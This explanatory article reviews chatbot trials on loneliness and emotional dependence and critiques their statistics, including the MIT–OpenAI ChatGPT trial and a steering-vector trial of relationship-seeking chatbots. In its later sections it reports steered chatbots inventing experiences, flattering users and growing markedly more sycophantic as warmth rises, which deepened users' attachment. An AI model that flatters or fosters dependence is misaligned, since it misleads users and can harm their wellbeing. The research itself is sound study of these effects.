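# Randomized and longitudinal trials of chatbot use: effects on loneliness, dependence and belief

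## What these trials measure and how they assign people

In randomized and longitudinal trials of chatbot use, researchers ask people to talk to an AI chatbot, use a different version of it, do something else or stop using it, and then measure them again days or weeks later. Some of the chatbots are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, which people use for work, searches and advice. Others are companion chatbots, such as Replika or the personas on Character.AI, which act as a friend or partner. Most of the trials track loneliness, contact with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot, and a few track beliefs.

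In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults before a trial. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily.

### Why a survey cannot settle the question

If a survey finds that the people who chat most with chatbots are also the loneliest, that result alone doesn't show why. Chatbots may have made them lonely, perhaps by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends. They may have been lonely already and turned to chatbots for company. Or something else may have caused both. For example, a student who moves to a new city may feel lonelier because she has lost her friends and chat more because her evenings are empty, without either causing the other.

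Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured. In *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, the analysis plan for a large French trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) propose a correlational analysis of AI use and loneliness that adjusts for age, gender, education, relationship status, household size and the number of friends a person had at fifteen. These adjustments would not account for a recent falling-out with a sister, for example.

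Surveying the same people repeatedly helps somewhat in identifying causes, because it shows which change came first. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*, summarised a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to use chatbots for company, and that use seemed to deepen their loneliness over time. But a third factor could also drive both changes over the year, so their order only suggests that one caused the other.

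### Assigning people by chance

A randomized controlled trial avoids this problem by assigning people at random to chat or not. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports the French trial, in which one group had to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). With that many people, random assignment puts nearly equal numbers of recently divorced or chronically shy people in each group, and it also balances troubles that no questionnaire asked about. Prior differences are therefore a poor explanation for why the chatting group ended the month lonelier than the other.

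Each group in a trial is called an arm. The control arm in the French trial did nothing in particular, while people in the chatbot arm talked to an AI and, at the researchers' request, spent time every day dwelling on their personal lives. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of that daily reflection, and keeping a diary might have had the same effect.

An active control gives the comparison group a task of its own. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which some first-year students chatted with "Sam", a chatbot set up as a caring friend, others texted a first-year student they did not know, and a third group wrote one sentence a day in a journal. If the Sam group does better than the journal group, having a daily task and receiving attention from researchers cannot fully explain the difference.

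Some people in the chatbot arm will give up after three days, and some in the control arm will chat about their marriage anyway. Intention-to-treat analysis compares people by the arm they were assigned to, so someone who was told to chat daily but never opened the app still counts in the chatbot arm. The people who keep going for 28 days are self-selected, and counting only them would bring back the selection bias that random assignment removed.

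Comparing people by the arm they were assigned to estimates the effect of asking them to chat. When some of them don't comply, this understates the effect of chatting itself. If chatting raised loneliness by 0.2 units in those who did it, but only half the chatbot arm complied and nobody in the control arm chatted, the estimated increase would be 0.1 units.

How much dilution matters depends on how well the researchers can enforce the assignment. Fréget and colleagues never saw the conversations and relied on participants to report how many days they had complied. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, could enforce the assignment more easily because they were keeping people away from AI and could use software that blocked more than thirty assistants.

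Preregistration means filing the hypotheses, outcomes and analysis with a dated registry before the results exist. The French team's registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), dates from 3 January 2026, and participants were due to start chatting on 26 January. Preregistration mainly makes it harder for a team to test many outcomes and write only about one that looks significant by chance. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A team that tests twenty unrelated outcomes, none of which the chatbot affects, therefore has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false positive. Fréget and colleagues named life satisfaction, loneliness and mood as their primary outcomes, and committed to a correction for multiple tests within each of three families of outcomes. They also recorded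 two opposed predictions, that daily conversations might help people sort out their worries or might encourage them to brood, so they could not later claim to have expected only the result they found.

### What the questionnaires ask

Loneliness is a feeling of lacking connection, so researchers have to ask people about it. They usually use the UCLA (University of California, Los Angeles) Loneliness Scale, which originally had 20 items. That is a lot to answer repeatedly, and many studies use an eight-item form, the ULS-8. Respondents rate how often statements apply to them, such as "I lack companionship" or "There is no one I can turn to". Two positive statements are scored in reverse; in *Loneliness and socio-demographic predictors of life satisfaction among Saudi young adults*, one of them is "I am an outgoing person". Each answer scores 1 to 4, so the total runs from 8 (least lonely)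 to 32. Some researchers report the average per item instead.

The short form loses little, since its scores correlate at 0.91 with those of the 20-item scale (1 would be a perfect correlation), according to *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Parental Phubbing Scale (PPPS)*. None of the eight items uses the word "lonely", which *Prevalence of loneliness and association with depressive and anxiety symptoms* explains as a guard against biased answers. Raw totals from different studies are not quite comparable, because the top answer is "often" in the Saudi questionnaire but "always" in the one used in *Network analysis of sleep disorders, anxiety, and loneliness*, and fewer people will tick "always".

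Fréget and colleagues used an even shorter version, the UCLA-3. Its three questions cover how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated. Each has three possible answers, and total scores range from 3 to 9. With only seven possible scores, it measures any one person's loneliness coarsely, but averages over thousands of people are still informative.

To measure socialization, researchers ask participants about their contact with other people, preferably in numbers. In the French trial, participants reported how many lunches and how many dinners they had eaten alone in the past seven days, and how many times they had met friends or relatives from outside the household, each from 0 to 7. Zhao and colleagues asked how many people participants had dealt with in person and how long they had spent socializing, partly through short daily surveys, which rely less on memory than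 a question about the past week.

There are good reasons to keep these meal and meeting counts separate from loneliness. A person can feel lonely at a full dinner table or content alone, and a chatbot could plausibly move the two in different directions. It might ease loneliness while reducing the time people spend with others, or make people unhappy enough to go back to their friends. A single score that mixed the two could show no change while both were changing. Fréget and colleagues wrote separate hypotheses for each. They call the counts "objective loneliness", an unfortunate label, since eating alone is not a feeling and the counts are still self-reported.

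Mood is a separate outcome from loneliness. UBC News reports that in the trial with Sam, students felt less negative after chatting with the bot than after writing in the journal, but their loneliness had not fallen two weeks later.

Emotional dependence is self-reported need for the chatbot and distress at being without it. There is less agreement on how to measure it. Kirk and colleagues' core measure was "separation distress", for which people rated each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. A companion measure, reliance, covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice. Some of this would be normal with a good doctor, so a raised reliance score is weaker evidence of trouble than a raised distress score.

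Problematic use is excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences, an idea that comes from research on the internet and gaming. Long hours alone don't make use problematic, so a programmer who spends six hours a day with an assistant and sleeps well doesn't have a problem. Someone who chats for only forty minutes may have one if they keep missing work because of it. Trials that measure both dependence and problematic use score them separately, since a person may miss the chatbot badly and still use it in moderation.

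### Five designs and the question each can answer

Some trials give everyone a chatbot and vary its interface or the topic of conversation. One example is the four-week trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It can show whether, for example, voice affects people differently from text, but not whether ChatGPT made anyone lonelier than they would have been without it, because every group used it. If loneliness falls in every group, the cause might be the chatbot, the season or the habit of filling in surveys.

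Trials that vary the chatbot's personality work in the same way, except that researchers can also adjust the strength of the trait. Kirk and colleagues altered the internal activations of a language model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned people to them. Because assignment was random, the resulting dose-response curve shows the causal effect of the chatbot's warmth on attachment. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and then none for a month, so that the researchers could also measure the effect of repeated exposure.

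To learn whether a chatbot helps lonely people, researchers have to compare it with another activity or with carrying on as usual. The result depends heavily on the comparison they choose. A chatbot might help more than writing a one-sentence journal entry but less than talking with a stranger. Which comparison matters depends on what a lonely person would do without the chatbot.

All of these trials introduce or adjust AI use. Zhao and colleagues point out that giving people AI can only reveal effects on new adopters, so they took it away, for two weeks in one arm and one day in the other. This design measures how AI affects people who already use it, and the effect of stopping need not be the reverse of the effect of starting. Someone who gives up an assistant after two years may have to relearn whom to ask for help, and may find the break refreshing for reasons that would fade by the third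 month.

Finally, a panel study follows people over time without assigning them to groups. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Almost nobody would agree to be randomly assigned to keep or drop a companion for a year, so panel studies are often the only evidence on long-term, freely chosen use. Such a study can show who gets lonelier and whether heavy use came before or after the change in loneliness. Concluding that one caused the other requires assuming that no important factor went unmeasured.

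### How to read an effect size

Most of the trials report their results as regression coefficients. The main equation in the French plan amounts to this:

loneliness at the end = α + β × (1 if assigned to chat, 0 if not) + γ × loneliness at the start + other characteristics + error

The main estimate is β, the average difference that assignment made between people who started out alike. α is a baseline constant, and γ accounts for the tendency of people who were lonely in January to be lonely in February.

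In a hypothetical trial that uses the ULS-8, both arms start with the same average score. The control arm finishes at an average of 18.0 and the chatbot arm at 18.5, so β is 0.5 points. Whether that is a large effect depends on how much people's scores vary at the start. If the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores around the average, is 5 points, the standardized effect is 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1 standard deviations. A half-point difference would result if half the people in the chatbot arm moved one answer up by one step. An effect of this size would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 54th.

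Real effects in this field are often small. Zhao and colleagues report that loneliness fell by 0.10 baseline standard deviations more in the two-week arm than in the one-day arm (β = −0.10). A difference of that size is hard for any one person to notice, but it could matter across millions of users if it lasts.

Detecting small effects requires large trials. Fréget and colleagues calculated that with 8,000 people completing the study, they would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that the trial with Sam had 296 students in three arms. With about 99 people per arm, the same calculation gives a threshold near 0.4, or somewhat lower after adjusting for starting loneliness. If a trial of that size finds no change in loneliness from a chatbot, a large benefit is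 unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a change of 0.1 in either direction.

Papers also report coefficients for variables that nobody assigned, in the same format as those for assigned variables. A coefficient for minutes of daily use gives the difference in loneliness associated with each extra minute. If participants chose their own minutes, this result is observational, like a survey result, even though it comes from a randomized trial, and lonelier people may have chatted longer. In the trial reported in OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes, but the researchers call that correlation "not causal".

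## The four-week MIT Media Lab and OpenAI trial

That correlation comes from the 28-day trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In March 2025, Fang, Liu and colleagues reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* that a chatbot's voice and the topics people discussed with it affected how lonely and how dependent they became. The abstract of their revised paper reports no significant effect of voice or topic. Both versions report that people who chose to chat for longer had worse scores.

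### Nine arms, all with ChatGPT

The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and analyzed data from the 981 who finished. They asked each person to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles both text and speech.

Each person got one of three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three instructions about what to discuss. This made nine arms, with an average of 109 people in each.

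People in the text arms typed messages and read the replies. For the voice arms, the researchers used ChatGPT's voice mode and changed its manner with a system prompt, the written instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. They instructed the engaging version to be lively and expressive, and the neutral version to be formal and emotionally reserved. They didn't have to train a new model, because GPT-4o generates speech itself instead of passing text to a separate reading program. Written instructions can therefore change its tone of voice as well as its wording.

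This is an easy way to make two voices, but it changes several things at once. If people had become more attached to the engaging voice, the trial could not have shown whether its sound or its words were the cause.

In the open-ended arms, people could talk about whatever they liked. People in the personal arms received a daily prompt about their own lives, such as a request to reflect on what they were most grateful for. The prompts in the non-personal arms covered subjects such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The personal prompts imitate use of a companion chatbot, and the non-personal ones imitate use of a general assistant. The imitation is rough, since someone who opens Replika at midnight usually has something on their mind, while a participant might reflect on gratitude only because it is that day's prompt.

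Because the trial crosses voice with topic, the researchers can use each participant's data to study the effects of both. To compare text with the engaging voice, they can pool all three topics, which gives about 327 people in each group instead of 109. The pooled comparison gives the average effect of the voice across the three topics, so it could hide an effect that occurs only in, say, personal conversations. To test for that effect, the researchers would have to compare groups of about 109.

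According to the MIT Media Lab, the team preregistered the trial and designed it to find the causal effects of platform features, such as the model's personality, and of types of use. Every arm used a chatbot, so the trial could only test which kinds of ChatGPT conversation are better or worse than others.

### Four outcomes, two of them without a true starting point

Fang and colleagues measured loneliness with the ULS-8, averaging the answers to give a score from 1 to 4. They measured socialization with the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale, which covers how many relatives and friends a person is in touch with, could confide in or could call on for help. Each answer scores from 0 to 5.

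The Lubben scale differs from the French trial's counts of solitary meals and meetings because it mostly describes the size of a person's network, which rarely changes much in a month. Someone who cancelled two dinners to stay in and use a chatbot would still have the same friends to call on, and probably the same score. A small change on this scale could therefore accompany a larger change in how people spend their evenings, or no change.

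The researchers measured emotional dependence with a nine-item scale they adapted from research on dependence between people, and problematic use with a questionnaire other researchers had written about ChatGPT use. Scores on both run from 1 to 5.

The researchers took baseline measures of loneliness and socialization before participants' first conversation with the chatbot. They first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of use, since it makes little sense to ask people how much they would miss a chatbot they haven't used. The trial can therefore only show how dependence changed between the end of the first week and the end of the fourth.

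Suppose the engaging voice makes people more dependent within the first week, before the first measurement. Their dependence would rise from 1.2 on the first day to 1.5 by the end of the week and stay there, while the text arms would stay at 1.2 throughout. The engaging voice would then have raised dependence by 0.3 points, but both groups would show no change between their first and last measurements. A regression that adjusts for the week-one score would also remove most of the effect, because that score already includes it.

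The researchers would still see the effect if they compared the final scores directly, without adjustment. That comparison is fair because assignment was random, but it is less precise than an adjusted one. The problem is worse for dependence than for problematic use if people take to a chatbot within days but need longer to start neglecting other things for it.

### How much people chatted

Participants chatted for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, or about two and a half hours over the 28 days. Individual daily averages ranged from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes. The trial produced more than 300,000 messages in 31,857 conversations, an average of slightly more than one conversation per participant per day.

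Two and a half hours is not much exposure for a study of emotional dependence, since a person could spend that long with a companion chatbot in one evening. Most participants seem to have treated the chatbot as a daily task, and the trial's findings about the different arms apply to use at about this level.

Time varied with the version of the chatbot:

| Version | Average minutes a day | Compared with text |
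|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | 28% longer |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | 42% longer |

The average in the text arms was below the required five minutes, so many people must have skipped days or stopped early. The longer times in the voice arms could mean that people enjoyed talking more than typing, but they could also reflect the pace of speech, since most people can read a reply faster than a chatbot can speak it. A minute of voice may therefore contain less conversation than a minute of text.

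These gaps also complicate the analysis because participants chose how long to use the chatbot beyond the minimum, and their assigned version influenced that choice.

### What the two versions report

In the March abstract, Fang and colleagues wrote that voice chatbots at first appeared to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text chatbots, but these advantages shrank with heavy use, especially with the neutral voice. Compared with open-ended conversation, personal topics slightly raised loneliness but tended to lower dependence. Non-personal topics were associated with greater dependence among heavy users.

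The team later changed the title to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* and rewrote the abstract. In the revised version by Fang and colleagues, none of these effects remains:

| | March 2025 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitle | *A Longitudinal Randomized Controlled Study* | *A Longitudinal Controlled Study* |
| Voice compared with text | Less loneliness and dependence, with a smaller advantage at high use | No significant effect |
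| Topic of conversation | Personal: slightly more loneliness, less dependence. Non-personal: more dependence among heavy users | No significant effect |
| More daily use | More loneliness, dependence and problematic use; less socialization | Consistently worse outcomes |
| Personal characteristics | Attachment tendencies linked to loneliness; trust in the chatbot linked to dependence | Trust and social attraction linked to dependence and problematic use |

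The subtitle no longer includes the word "randomized", but the team still describes the study as a randomized controlled experiment in the abstract. The participants, arms and number of messages are the same in both versions.

In the revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report that both the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across the conditions. In the March results, for instance, personal conversations contained more emotional expression than non-personal ones. So the prompts changed the conversations, but the trial detected no resulting difference in how lonely or dependent people were. Such a difference could still exist and be too small for a trial of this size to detect.

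News coverage spread the March version. Fortune (2025) wrote that ChatGPT might be making its most loyal users lonelier, and quoted the March abstract on daily use. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT use* included the line "Higher chatbot usage translates to higher loneliness". The revision kept the link between time and loneliness, though "translates to" presents a correlation as a cause. The revision dropped the claims about voice and topic, but they still circulate. In June 2026, a Stanford research repository still listed the paper by Fang and colleagues under its March title and abstract.

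### Two analyses in the March paper

Fang and colleagues don't explain the change in their revised abstract or name the statistical model behind the new result. But the March paper already contained two analyses with conflicting results for the arms. No arm had a significant effect in the mixed model, but the researchers marked arm effects as significant in an ordinary least squares regression.

The two methods differ in how they treat repeated answers from the same person. The mixed model used 4,905 rows of data, which is 981 people times five. In simplified form, such a model is:

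score of a person in a given week = α + effect of the arm + other predictors + u + ε

Here u is a person's lasting tendency to score high or low, and ε is whatever is particular to that week. A woman who was lonely before the trial will probably be lonely in every survey. The u term accounts for her consistently high scores, so they don't count as five separate pieces of evidence about her arm.

Ordinary least squares has no u, so it treats each row as if it came from a different person. That is fine when each person supplies one row, but Fang and colleagues' regression very probably counted each participant five times. They listed 981 observations under the regression but reported 4,896 degrees of freedom. Degrees of freedom are the number of rows minus the number of estimated coefficients, so 981 rows can't give more than 980. The reported figure is exactly what 4,905 rows, or five per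 participant, and nine coefficients would give.

If so, the regression made the evidence look stronger than it was. Asking one person five times whether she has friends to call on is not like asking five people. For a condition that stays the same throughout, as each person's arm did, the correct standard error (the margin of uncertainty around an estimate) is larger than the one from ordinary least squares by a factor of about

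√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of rows per person and ρ is the correlation between a person's answers at different times. Suppose that ρ is 0.8, which is plausible for something as stable as loneliness. With five rows per person, the factor is √4.2, or about 2.05. An estimate that seemed to lie 3 standard errors from zero (p = 0.003) would then lie only about 1.5 from zero (p = 0.14). If a regression adjusts for starting scores, the remaining correlation is lower and so is the correction. At a ρ of 0.5 the factor would be 1.7.

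The researchers also set a lenient threshold in this regression. They put stars on coefficients from p < 0.1 instead of p < 0.05.

The revised conclusion agrees with the mixed model from March. The team may have chosen to rely on that model and drop the other one, which would have been sensible, or they may have run a new analysis. Either way, the arm effects in the paper's own mixed model did not support the March abstract's claims about voice and topic.

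### Comparing people who chatted for equally long

The March claim that the benefits of voice faded with heavy use has another weakness, separate from the multiple rows of data per participant. It rests on a comparison between people who chatted a little and people who chatted a lot, so it does not show that anyone felt better at first and worse later in the four weeks, as "faded" suggests.

To make such a comparison, researchers add an interaction to the regression, a term that lets the effect of voice depend on minutes:

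loneliness = α + β₁ × voice + β₂ × minutes + β₃ × (voice × minutes) + error

Fang and colleagues expressed daily time in standard deviations from the average, so at average use the time variable is 0 and the difference between voice and text is β₁. At one standard deviation above average, the difference is β₁ + β₃. For example, if β₁ were −0.06 and β₃ were 0.03 (invented numbers), voice users would be 0.06 points less lonely than text users at average use, 0.03 points less lonely at one standard deviation above average, and equally lonely at two.

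Participants chose how long to use the chatbot after the researchers had assigned them to voice or text. Random assignment therefore makes the voice arms as a whole comparable with the text arms as a whole, but it doesn't make people who used voice for six minutes comparable with people who used text for six minutes.

Suppose that neither voice nor text affects loneliness, but lonely people chat for longer than others and voice makes everyone chat for longer. In the text arms, lonely people chat for six minutes and the others for four. In the voice arms, lonely people chat for eight minutes and the others for six. Among people who chatted for six minutes, all the text users are lonely and none of the voice users are, so voice appears to reduce loneliness even though it has no effect.

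The actual gaps were 1.2 minutes for the neutral voice and 1.8 minutes for the engaging one, so a milder form of this bias is likely if lonelier people chatted for longer. The bias would have made voice look better than text, which is the direction of the March result. Comparing whole arms, regardless of how long people chatted, avoids the problem.

### What many coefficients do to significance

The number of tests also matters. Each outcome has nine estimated coefficients, including a constant that nobody tests. Testing the other eight for each of the four outcomes makes 32 tests.

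If none of the 32 variables were related to the outcomes, testing them would still produce an average of 1.6 significant results at p < 0.05 (32 × 0.05) and 3.2 at p < 0.1. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 81% at p < 0.05 (1 − 0.95³²) and 97% at p < 0.1 (1 − 0.9³²).

The tests in this trial aren't independent. Lonely people tend to have fewer friends to call on, so if chance makes one arm lonelier, that arm will often score lower on socialization too. False positives therefore tend to occur together. This lowers the chance of having any but doesn't change their average number, and a group of them is more convincing than a single one. A reader who sees that voice users did better on both loneliness and dependence may take the second result as confirmation of the first, when the same chance imbalance could have produced both.

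Interactions between daily minutes and the two voices and two topics add four coefficients per outcome, or 16 across the four outcomes. The March finding that non-personal topics went with more dependence among heavy users is one of these interactions. It concerns one of three topics and one of four outcomes, and it holds only in part of the range of use. Without a prediction registered in advance for that combination, it could easily be one of the false positives.

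The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 32 tests, a result would need p < 0.0016. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it also makes real effects harder to detect, especially small ones. Preregistration helps only if the plan is specific. If a plan names four outcomes but not the regression, researchers can still choose between a mixed model and ordinary least squares after seeing the results of both.

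### How large the link with daily use is

Fang and colleagues reported a coefficient for daily time with each outcome in March. Because they had converted daily time to standard deviations, a coefficient of 0.03 does not mean 0.03 points per minute. It means that a person whose daily time was one standard deviation above another's scored 0.03 points higher on the scale:

| Outcome | Scale | Coefficient for daily time | Share of the scale's range |
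|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 0.03 | 1% |
| Socialization | 0 to 5 | −0.05 | 1% |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | 0.10 | 2.5% |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 1% |

All four coefficients link more use to worse outcomes, but three of them are tiny. The loneliness coefficient amounts to 0.24 points on the ULS-8 total. That is about the difference there would be if one in four heavier users scored one step higher on a single item and the rest answered exactly as lighter users did.

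Use was most strongly linked to dependence. The coefficient of 0.10 comes to 0.9 points over the scale's nine items, so a person one standard deviation higher in use scored, on average, slightly less than one step higher on a single item. The strength of this link isn't surprising, because people who need a chatbot will open it more often, whatever it does to them, and some of what a dependence scale measures is close to wanting to use the chatbot.

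If the relation is linear, the predicted differences are larger for the heaviest users. Assuming a standard deviation of 4 minutes, the person who averaged 27.65 minutes a day would be 5.6 standard deviations above the mean, with a predicted difference from the average user of 0.17 points in loneliness and 0.56 in dependence. But the average was only 5.32 minutes and hardly anyone chatted that much, so the slope depends mostly on people who used the chatbot for perhaps two to ten minutes a day. It is weak evidence about people who use a chatbot for half an hour a day, and even weaker evidence about those who use one for three hours.

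When the results came out, Fang cautioned in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness* against concluding from these coefficients that more use will necessarily harm people. She explained that the study had not controlled the time people spent using the chatbot as a main factor.

The link between heavier use and worse outcomes has held up better than the effects of voice and topic. It appeared in March for all four outcomes, and in the revised abstract the team still reports "consistently worse" outcomes for people who chose to use the chatbot more, regardless of their arm. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but people who were already struggling may have chatted for longer.

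### Trust, attachment and earlier use of companions

The researchers also looked at which participants fared worse. In March, they reported that people more prone to emotional attachment in their relationships were lonelier at the end of the trial, and that people who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it. People who had used companion chatbots before the trial also scored higher on dependence and problematic use. In the revised abstract, the researchers again report on trust and add social attraction, roughly how far a person sees the chatbot as a potential friend. Both are associated with higher dependence and more problematic use.

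Fang and colleagues presented the March links as exploratory: they searched the data for patterns instead of testing a prediction made beforehand. The risk of chance findings from multiple tests is greater here, because a long survey offers dozens of traits to test against four outcomes. Exploratory links are best treated as ideas to test in the next trial, and they become much more credible when a different team finds them in different people.

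Even if the links are real, they are also hard to interpret. Trust could make people dependent, because someone who believes a chatbot's advice has more reason to go back for it. But a person who comes to rely on a chatbot may also start to trust it more, or talk themselves into trusting it. Social attraction has the same problem, and it also overlaps with dependence, since someone who thinks of ChatGPT as a friend will probably say they would miss it.

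Participants' earlier use of companion chatbots came before the trial, so the trial cannot have caused it. But the first measurement of dependence came only after one week. Someone who had spent a year talking to a Character.AI persona may already have been prone to depend on any chatbot, which could explain a high score at that point. The trial therefore can't distinguish people who arrived with that tendency from people who developed it over four weeks of using ChatGPT. Earlier companion use is still useful as a warning sign, since it would be reasonable to expect a higher dependence score from someone who already uses a companion than from a newcomer.

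Researchers can randomize how much a chatbot behaves like a friend, but not people's attachment styles or their history with companion chatbots. The system prompts in this trial varied the chatbot's behavior fairly mildly. The engaging voice was livelier than the neutral one, but its instructions did not tell it to build a relationship with the user, and people heard it for only about six minutes a day.

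## Trials that vary how warm or relationship-seeking the chatbot is

Kirk and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford built five versions of a chatbot that differed in how strongly they tried to form a relationship with the user. Between April and June 2025, each participant talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. People became more attached to the warmer versions, even though they enjoyed them slightly less as the weeks went by. Their mental health and social lives ended up about the same as those of people who talked to the colder versions.

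### How a steering vector works

The team used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download and alter. The model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer turns every word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations and passes them to the next layer. A steering vector is a list of the same length that, when added to the activations, shifts the model's replies toward a particular trait, such as friendliness.

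To find a vector for relationship-seeking, the researchers first had language models write thousands of conversations with two alternative replies to the user. In the warm reply, the chatbot tries to build a relationship by joking, showing emotion, claiming to have had experiences or confiding in the user. The cold reply is formal and distant. If a user mentions a bad night's sleep, the chatbot might say it had been worrying about them in the warm reply and list three causes of insomnia in the cold one. The team ended up with 16,141 examples and kept 245 for testing.

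The simplest way to get a direction from such examples is to average the activations for each kind of reply and subtract one average from the other. Kirk and colleagues trained the vector directly instead. In simplified form, their method takes a candidate vector v and calculates how much adding it changes the probability of each reply:

score = log(P(warm reply with v) ÷ P(warm reply without v)) − log(P(cold reply with v) ÷ P(cold reply without v))

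If adding v doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one, the score is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. Training adjusts v in small steps to raise this score across the examples. About half the time, at random, the program subtracts v and trains for the opposite result, so that the same vector works in both directions. The model's own parameters don't change.

The researchers trained 32 vectors on two sizes of the model and chose one for layer 31 of the larger model, because it changed the replies strongly and kept them coherent. During a conversation, the software applies it to everything that passes through that layer:

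new activations = original activations + λ × v

At λ = 1 the software adds the vector, which gives the warmest version in the trial. At λ = −1 it subtracts the vector, which gives the coldest. At λ = 0 the model behaves normally. The other two versions used 0.5 and −0.5.

### Why the multiplier counts as a dose

Researchers usually make a chatbot warmer by prompting it to be. But it is hard to know how much warmer "very friendly" is than "friendly", and users can often get the chatbot to drop the tone it was given. If a multiplier sets the warmth instead, researchers can halve or double the multiplier and randomly assign its value, as a drug trial assigns doses.

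The trial only works if people perceive the dose as intended. In a separate study with 297 people, ratings of the chatbot's warmth rose linearly with λ, while ratings of its coherence barely changed. The team also compared steering with prompting, using another AI model to score relationship-seeking on a 10-point scale. One unit of λ added 2.39 points, while an equivalent step in a written prompt added 1.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through, the steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points and the prompted models' scores by about 4. That test used λ = ±1.5, which is stronger than any dose in the trial, so the milder versions may have changed more when asked. The unsteered version did change easily when asked, which is one reason the main comparison sets the two warm versions against the two cold ones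 and leaves out λ = 0.

A bigger problem is that humor, displays of emotion, made-up experiences and flattery all increase together as λ rises. On tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the model's average score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. Someone who grew attached to a warm version may therefore have responded to its jokes or to being agreed with.

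### Twenty conversations in four weeks

Of the 2,028 UK adults who signed up, about 400 at each dose, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the final session. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes on each of 20 weekdays. The researchers also randomly assigned half of them to discuss emotional and personal topics and the other half to debate UK policy. Separately, they randomly gave half the participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference to most outcomes.

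The parallel trial, in which people had only one conversation, gives some idea of what a month of chatting adds. But the researchers didn't assign people to the two trials at random, so a comparison between them is observational.

The main differences between the warm and cold versions, in points on scales from 0 to 100, were:

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
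| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the difference |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all arms, faster in the warm ones |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | Fell in all arms, faster in the warm ones |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Two measurements, at the start and end |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | No significant change after the first week |
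| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 | One measurement, at the end |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 | One measurement, at the end |

### Liking fell a little while attachment grew

The warm chatbots' lead in the first row shrank partly because people tired of them, and their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session. Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people getting used to the cold chatbots, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session. The warm versions lost only about 3 points out of 100 over the month and were still ahead at the end. Even so, the first session overstated how much more people would enjoy a warm chatbot a month later, which matters because AI companies often train models on people's preferences after a single exchange.

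By contrast, attachment increased. Participants rated their separation distress every Friday, and it rose by an average of 1.92 points a week. The gap between the warm and cold versions widened by roughly 0.9 points a week.

Most of the apparent rise in attachment came in the last week. The conversations were then ending for good, so the same question referred to a larger loss than it had on earlier Fridays, which may account for some of the rise. The average 6-point gap between the warm and cold versions is more reliable, because everyone answered the same question at the same time.

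To get evidence that didn't depend on questionnaires, the researchers also told participants at the end of the month that the servers would shut down, and let them choose between saying goodbye to their chatbot and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants earned nothing extra for staying to say goodbye, but 44% did. Their average sadness score was 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who finished immediately.

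Some people probably said goodbye out of politeness, since plenty of people say "please" to chatbots. Goodbye rates didn't differ significantly between warm and cold versions overall, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Of those who did, 15.8% felt more negative about that chatbot afterward, compared with at most 3.5% for any other version. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after one. If 44% said goodbye after a month, that implies roughly 28% did after a single conversation. Repeated contact may have given people a reason beyond politeness to say goodbye, but participants weren't randomly assigned between the two trials.

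### The response is mostly a curve

To find the shape of the response, Kirk and colleagues fitted equations of this form:

outcome = a + bλ + cλ² + dλ³

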